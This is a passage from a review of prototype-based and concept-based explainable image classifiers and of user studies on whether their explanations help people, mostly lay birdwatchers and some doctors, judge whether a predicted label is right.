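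The other explanation is that the shortlist may not include the right species. Nguyen and colleagues also show a chipping sparrow that CHM-Corr first labelled a Baird's sparrow. As the user tried new patches, the label changed to clay-colored sparrow, then vesper sparrow, then Savannah sparrow, but never to chipping sparrow. They write that the user could not decide from these explanations.

This limit probably explains little of the result. Users only have to reject the wrong label, not find the right one, and seeing a series of four different labels is itself a reason for doubt. People rejected 62.11% of the wrong labels that changed to another wrong species, almost the same share as when the right species appeared. If every wrong label had changed to the right one and people had rejected 65.43% of them, their rejection rate would have risen by six points and their accuracy in a balanced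 test by three, which is less than the study could detect.

### Correcting parts and features

Later researchers have let people correct other kinds of explanation, though many measured the effect on the classifier rather than on its users. Two studies used classifiers that compare a picture with a learned set of typical image parts. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, trained a bird classifier on photographs with added coloured squares, and 31 lay people removed the parts that depended on the squares. They removed 81 parts on average, and accuracy fell by only half a point. Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpretability*, had 54 people split parts that mixed different things, such as a head and a wing. On birds, people rated 88% of the split parts as more consistent than before. Neither study tested whether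 people then judged labels better.

The studies that measured people's own accuracy used concept bottleneck models. These models first predict which named features a picture has, such as a striped chest, and then calculate the label from those features alone. If the model misses the stripes, the user can switch that feature on and see whether the label changes.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested this with 12 doctors and trainees experienced in dermatology, who each diagnosed ten pictures of skin. The seven who changed features got 78.6% of diagnoses right on average, and the five who left them alone got 78.0%. In a second experiment, lay people played blackjack with advice from a model. Those who changed features agreed with the model more often, but their decisions were not significantly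 more accurate. Correcting the features often failed to improve the model's answer because the model did not weight them as people expected.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (September 2026). They asked 342 people to tell Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows in ten CUB photographs. The model was right on eight of the ten. Each person received one of four levels of help.

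| Help | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| The model's label | 79% |
| Label and six features, fixed | 82% |
| Label and six features, adjustable | 83% |

Letting people change the features added one point, almost exactly as much as CHM-Corr++ added. With either display of features, people did significantly better than with no help, but not significantly better than with the label alone.

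Bogani and colleagues found a stronger effect among people who used the controls. Of the 86 who could change features, 30 never did. Excluding them raises the group's accuracy to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the label alone. People were also more likely to change features that the model had got wrong (33%) than those it had got right (5%).

Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that the people who used the controls may simply have been more careful. They doubt that this is the whole explanation, because excluding inactive users made no comparable difference in a parallel experiment on fraudulent emails. But care may help more in inspecting a bird's markings than in judging the tone of an email.

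The averages also suggest that the inactive users were less careful than most. The whole group averaged 83% and the active users 86%, so the inactive users must have averaged about 77%. They saw the same label and features as the people with the fixed display, who averaged 82%. Typical participants who happened not to use the controls should have scored about the same. Dropping the inactive users while keeping their counterparts in the other groups therefore makes the controls look more useful than they were.

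## Do people see the same match that the model sees?

People often see no likeness between patches that the model matches. A marked pair helps a person check a label only if the person can judge whether the two patches match. In the main study of this question, people's ratings of how alike the patches were had no clear relation to the scores of the classifiers that made the pairs. Researchers have also made a classifier match a bird's belly in a photograph to a stored picture of a bird's head, without visibly changing the photograph.

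Most of this evidence concerns a second family of classifiers that explain labels through matching patches. These classifiers compare every query image with the same stored set of training patches, called prototypes, whereas EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr search the training images for each query.

### Adding up resemblances to stored patches

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the model for this family, ProtoPNet. Its network turns the query image into the usual 49 patch embeddings. During training it also learns ten prototypes for each of the 200 species in CUB, 2,000 in all. Each prototype p is a list of numbers as long as a patch embedding z. ProtoPNet measures the distance from the prototype to every patch in the query image and keeps the highest score:

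s(p) = max over z of log[(‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)]

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the two embeddings are identical. The score is close to zero when no patch resembles the prototype and rises steeply as the distance shrinks. In one photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the head prototype for that species scored 3.954 and the one for Brewer's sparrow scored 1.447. These scores correspond to a squared distance about 16 times as large for Brewer's sparrow.

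ProtoPNet calculates the total for a species by multiplying each score by a weight and adding up the results. Training begins with a weight of 1 for the species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all the others. Later, training pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that a label depends mainly on resemblance to its own species. For a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.499 and the wing 4.392. These two parts would contribute almost 10.9 points with weights of 1.

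Each prototype is learned as a list of numbers, which a user cannot view as a picture. Training therefore replaces each prototype with the nearest patch embedding from a training image of the same species, so the user can see the patch it came from.

Training also adds a penalty, absent from CHM-Corr, when a patch from one species lies close to a prototype of another. This pushes the prototypes towards features that set a species apart.

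Researchers can also inspect a stored set before anyone uses the classifier, and delete a prototype that shows only leaves. With CHM-Corr, any patch in the training set may appear in an explanation. But searching the training set can find a bird in the same pose as the query bird, while a stored set may not contain one. ProtoPNet also finds a nearest patch for every prototype in every image, even when the part that the prototype shows is hidden. A user who sees the box but not the score can't tell whether the patch is a strong match or only the closest of 49 poor ones.

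Single ProtoPNets labelled between 76.1% and 80.2% of cropped CUB photographs correctly, at most 3.5 points below the same networks without prototypes.

### Trees and movable parts

ProtoPNet shows a user the ten prototypes of the predicted species, but all 2,000 comparisons can affect the label. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, reduced the number of comparisons by arranging prototypes in a decision tree called ProtoTree. Each fork has one prototype. The image goes right, meaning that the part is present, with probability exp(−d), where d is the distance from the prototype to the nearest patch in the image. Otherwise it goes left.

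The probability of reaching the end of a branch is the product of the probabilities along it. In one example, the branch for a scarlet tanager requires a red chest, a black wing and no black stripe near the eye. If the probabilities that these parts are present were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the branch's probability would be 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.1), or about 0.65. The missing stripe counts as evidence, whereas CHM-Corr's boxes can only mark what two images share.

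A finished tree for CUB has about 202 prototypes, and a user has to follow at most nine decisions. ProtoTree labelled 82.2% of the photographs correctly. Nauta and colleagues compare this with 79.2% for ProtoPNet, but the ProtoPNet in that comparison used a smaller network.

*Deformable ProtoPNet* (Donnelly, Barnett and Chen, 2021) splits each prototype into four or nine parts that can shift separately, so a head and a tail can still match when the bird's pose changes. The score is the sum of the parts' cosine similarities. All the parts of a prototype come from one training image, so a user can see them together.

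With four parts and a ResNet-50 network, this model reached 86.4% accuracy on uncropped CUB photographs, compared with 81.1% for a retrained ProtoPNet. It also reached 86.4% when the parts could not move, so the improvement in this setting came from other changes in training. Movable parts may still make the boxes easier to follow, but the paper did not test this with people.

### What people made of the matches

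Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) were the first to test ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with people. Their framework, *HIVE*, compares different kinds of visual explanation on the same tasks. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid jobs. Most participants knew little about machine learning. The researchers hid the class names so that participants would have to rely on the explanations.

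In the agreement task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and picked the one they thought was right. Guessing would be right 50% of the time in the first task and 25% in the second.

Kim and colleagues simplified both prototype methods after pilot tests. For ProtoPNet, they showed the matched patches without most of the arithmetic and asked people to rate how similar each pair looked. The full ProtoTree had 511 forks, so people saw all but the model's last two decisions and made those two themselves.

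The table gives the results for bird photographs, in percent. BagNet is a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions and displays it as a heatmap. The last column covers only photographs that the classifier labelled correctly.

| Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected | Right prediction picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4 | 32.8 | 71.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 42.4 | 45.6 |
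| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 46.4 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 37.2 | 33.8 |

People who saw ProtoPNet's matches rejected more wrong predictions than those who saw the other explanations, but fewer than half. By the formulas used for the 2022 study, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.53. For people who saw ProtoTree's explanations it was about 0.09, meaning they could barely tell right predictions from wrong ones. These values can't be compared with the 1.17 for CHM-Corr users, because those users knew the species' name and had seen photographs of it.

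The distinction task roughly measures how often people agreed with ProtoTree about a single patch. To pick the right prediction, a person had to make the last two decisions as the tree did. If the chance of agreeing was the same at each fork, a score of 33.8% means that people agreed with the tree about 58% of the time at each fork, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Unfamiliarity with decision trees does not explain this. When Kim and colleagues asked participants whether a simple tree's predictions were right, the participants answered correctly 86.5% of the time. In another version of the agreement task, people looked for the first step in ProtoTree's explanation that they disagreed with. They scored 52.8%, not significantly better than guessing.

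The similarity ratings for ProtoTree support the same conclusion. The correlation between people's ratings and the model's scores was 0.06, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relation.

The evidence for ProtoPNet is much less clear. Its scores are not on a common scale across images, so Kim and colleagues correlated ranks, with a negative correlation indicating agreement. The correlations were −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other. Neither was statistically significant, and they concluded that people and the model judge similarity differently. But the published p-values are consistent with correlations over only about ten points, too few for even a fairly strong relation to reach significance, and −0.52 is in the direction that agreement predicts. The result is therefore only weak evidence that people disagreed with ProtoPNet, though it doesn't show that they agreed.

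*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects to the design more broadly, arguing that people give unreliable answers when they rate a vague idea such as similarity on a fine-grained scale. It also objects that HIVE sorts the prototypes by class and hides the model's scores, even though many of these classifiers depend on those scores. Hiding the scores could well have lowered people's accuracy with ProtoPNet, because a weak match then looks as important as a strong one. But it can't explain the low correlation for ProtoTree, because that correlation compares people's ratings directly with the model's scores.

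### A head on a stomach

A classifier and a person can disagree about whether two patches match, because patches with close embeddings may not look alike. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense to people only if two conditions hold: patches that the network scores as similar must look similar to a person, and patches that look similar to a person must get similar scores from the network. They tested each condition with one experiment.

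For the first, they took a photograph of a bird in which ProtoPNet had correctly matched a head prototype to the head. They then searched for small changes to the pixels that would raise the prototype's score at another place, such as the stomach, and lower it at the head. No color value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 256 steps, which is too little for a person to notice. After the changes, ProtoPNet matched the head prototype to the stomach with a high score and still gave the bird the right label.

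Hoffmann and colleagues repeated this on 200 correctly labelled photographs, trying to move each of the five highest-scoring prototypes. They moved at least one on 99.5% of the photographs using a ResNet-18 network and on 93.0% using ResNet-34. Training the networks on altered images cut these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 20 points.

Nobody alters a birdwatcher's photographs in this way, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often such matches occur in practice. But it shows that the network's measure of similarity can differ completely from ours while the label stays the same.

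The second experiment is closer to everyday use. JPEG compression makes image files smaller and leaves faint traces that people hardly notice. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species and left the rest unchanged. A similar difference could arise if a hospital imaged one disease with one machine and another disease with a different one.

| Accuracy by test photographs and network inside ProtoPNet | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | VGG-19 |
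|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed as in training | 80.2% | 82.1% | 81.1% |
| None compressed | 44.8% | 46.1% | 49.6% |

Once the compression was gone, the networks correctly labelled fewer than one in five photographs of the species whose images had been compressed, while accuracy on the other species stayed the same. The networks had evidently learned to use traces of the compression. The explanations didn't show this. They showed heads and wings matched to other heads and wings, which a person would have found sensible.

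Compressing randomly chosen photographs during training largely fixed the problem. All three networks then scored between 74% and 78% on both kinds of test photograph, and the prototype scores changed less when researchers removed the compression. This works only if researchers already know which hidden property to vary.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested only ProtoPNet. EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr could have the same weakness because they also compare patches by their embeddings, although they do not learn those embeddings together with a set of prototypes.

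Mismatches also occur without manipulation. Nauta and colleagues found that it was sometimes unclear why ProtoTree had scored an image as very similar to a prototype, and *Deformable ProtoPNet* reports pairs of parts that have high similarity scores but different meanings.

### Naming the property, or teaching the network what looks alike

One response is to tell the user what kind of similarity the network has found. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Nauta et al., 2020) does this for ProtoPNet's prototypes by adding a note on whether color or shape mattered most. The importance of a property can be tested by changing only that property of the image, such as its colors, and measuring how far the similarity score falls.

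Such a note could help with the red cardinal that CHM-Corr labelled a summer tanager. A user who reads that the match is based on color knows that it does little to distinguish two red species. But the note can only include properties that someone thought to test. Nobody could have learned from a list of color, shape and texture that the network was reacting to compression.

Another response is to change the network until its matches agree with people's judgement. Liu and colleagues did this for whole images, which helped lay people classify chest X-rays. No comparable result seems to exist for matched patches.

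The closest work is by Michalski and colleagues, who let people correct prototypes after training. Participants first flagged a prototype if its patches seemed to show different things. They then sorted the patches into two groups, and the network used these groups to split the prototype. Finally, participants judged whether each half was more consistent than the original. A consistent prototype is easier to understand, but it can still match the wrong part of a particular query image.

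People may also interpret a prototype differently than the researchers do. In the 2025 experiment with coloured squares, Donnelly and colleagues had found that 27 of the 1,509 prototypes clearly depended on the squares, but participants removed three times as many on average. Some of the additional prototypes they removed may have depended partly on the squares.

Training a network to see as lay people do could also make it discard a detail that they overlook but that it can use to tell two species apart.

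### Liking an explanation and deciding well

Many recent papers test whether prototypes make sense to people, but not whether they help people make decisions. In *Tell me why* (2025), people looked at 50 images for each prototype and judged whether it always marked the same thing. One prototype marked a bird's breast every time. *Tell me why* notes that measuring the effect on decisions would take a more complex study like HIVE.

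*DisParQ* (2026) tested separately whether people find the parts consistent and whether they can use the explanations to predict the model's reasoning. Each of its 120 participants answered 21 questions rating consistency, which had no right answer, and 21 prediction questions, which did. The prediction task comes closer to testing whether people see the same match as the model, but participants did not have to catch a wrong label.

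In *ProDG* (2026), people saw an image with two explanations, one built from the classes that the network had scored highest and one from random classes. They chose the better match significantly more often than chance on ImageNet. *EPIC* also found that people could tell prototypical parts apart better than chance, although its participants had trouble recognising wrong labels. Both results are compatible with people being poor at catching the network's errors, because parts from a random ImageNet class may come from a truck when the image shows a dog, whereas a wrong label usually comes with parts that closely resemble the image.

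In HIVE, participants valued the explanations even though they often could not use them to tell right predictions from wrong ones. They rated their understanding of the explanations at 3.7 before the task and 3.8 after it, between "fair" and "good". After they saw their scores, the average fell to 3.5. They also said they would choose a model without explanations over one with them only if it was 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate, depending on the risk involved.

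### Doctors and matching images

Doctors should be better than lay birdwatchers at judging whether two patches match, because they know which features matter. But the studies with doctors are small and do not show that this knowledge keeps doctors from being misled by wrong predictions.

*Proto-Caps* reports a test in which six radiologists diagnosed lung nodules with the help of a classifier. They saw its prediction alone, the prediction with scores for the nodule's attributes, or the prediction with the scores and prototypes illustrating the attributes. The explanations made the radiologists more accurate when the prediction was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The radiologists still said that the explanations fitted their own criteria and guided them usefully. One would expect this if explanations mainly persuade people to accept the prediction, although six radiologists are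 too few to measure the size of the effect.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises a 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues of which explanation format helps radiologists most. Radiologists who saw explanations based on features of the image in front of them became more accurate and more open to the AI's advice than those who saw explanations based on prototypes. The format affected how much they relied on the AI largely without their noticing, so asking them which format they trusted would not have revealed this effect.

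Other medical studies collected only opinions. In *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning*, two radiologists scored the clinical significance of five benign and five malignant prototypes from breast scans. They also said whether ProtoPNet's measure of similarity agreed with theirs and how far they trusted its classifications. *GRAPE* (2026), which applies prototypes to chest X-rays, warns that a prototype can look clinically plausible without reflecting how the model classifies images, and that its similarity maps could anchor a doctor's diagnosis.

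The most encouraging medical results come from systems that search past cases, as CHM-Corr searches its training set, but leave the diagnosis to the doctor. In *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, trainee radiologists marked regions of a lung scan and the software retrieved similar cases. Their accuracy was 53.6% with the software and 35.7% without it, but the study was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.302).

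Results were also better with retrieval in earlier tests on lung scans that the same paper cites. Haubold and colleagues found a significant rise among residents, from 18.4% to 33.6%. Pogarell and colleagues reported a rise from 30% to 85.3% for students and from 60.7% to 93.3% for residents. *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions* also found a significant improvement on MRI scans, where accuracy with the usual reference tools was 55.88%.

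These gains don't carry over directly to the accept-or-reject task. The doctors had no predicted label to accept, so the retrieved cases could suggest several diagnoses instead of supporting one. The comparison was also with the doctors' usual resources or with none, not with the same cases shown without marked regions. The results do suggest that similar images can help people who know what to look for in them.

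### What to make of a pair that does not look alike

A user who sees no resemblance between two matched patches has reason to reject the label only if such pairs are more common with wrong labels than with right ones. In HIVE, people rejected 46.4% of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions and 26.8% of its right ones, which gives a rough idea of how much more common unconvincing explanations are with wrong labels.

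At an accuracy of 79.2%, ProtoPNet would label 792 of 1,000 photographs correctly and 208 wrongly. People would find the explanation unconvincing for about 212 of the right labels and 97 of the wrong ones. So when people found an explanation unconvincing, the label would still be right about 69% of the time. For ProtoTree, the same calculation gives 81%, almost the same as its overall accuracy of 82%, so a person who found its explanation unconvincing would learn almost nothing about whether the label was right.

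When two matched patches look different to a user, the model's score for the pair would help the user interpret the mismatch. A low score is consistent with the user's judgment that the part is missing, which weakens the evidence for the label. A high score means the network has responded to something the user can't see. CHM-Corr doesn't display scores for individual pairs, so its users can't tell these cases apart.

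Even a convincing match may not justify the classification. One ProtoTree used a green leaf to distinguish gray catbirds from black terns, which usually appear against sky or water. Anyone can see that the two leaves match, but also that a leaf is a poor reason to name a bird. A matching black mask on two shrikes of different species is harder to dismiss, because the mask is a real feature of both.

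In medicine, a high score for patches that look different is especially hard to interpret. The network may have detected a trace of the scanner, or a real sign of disease that doctors have not learned to recognise. The boxes would look the same either way, so a doctor would need to know how the classifier performs on scans from other machines to tell which is more likely.
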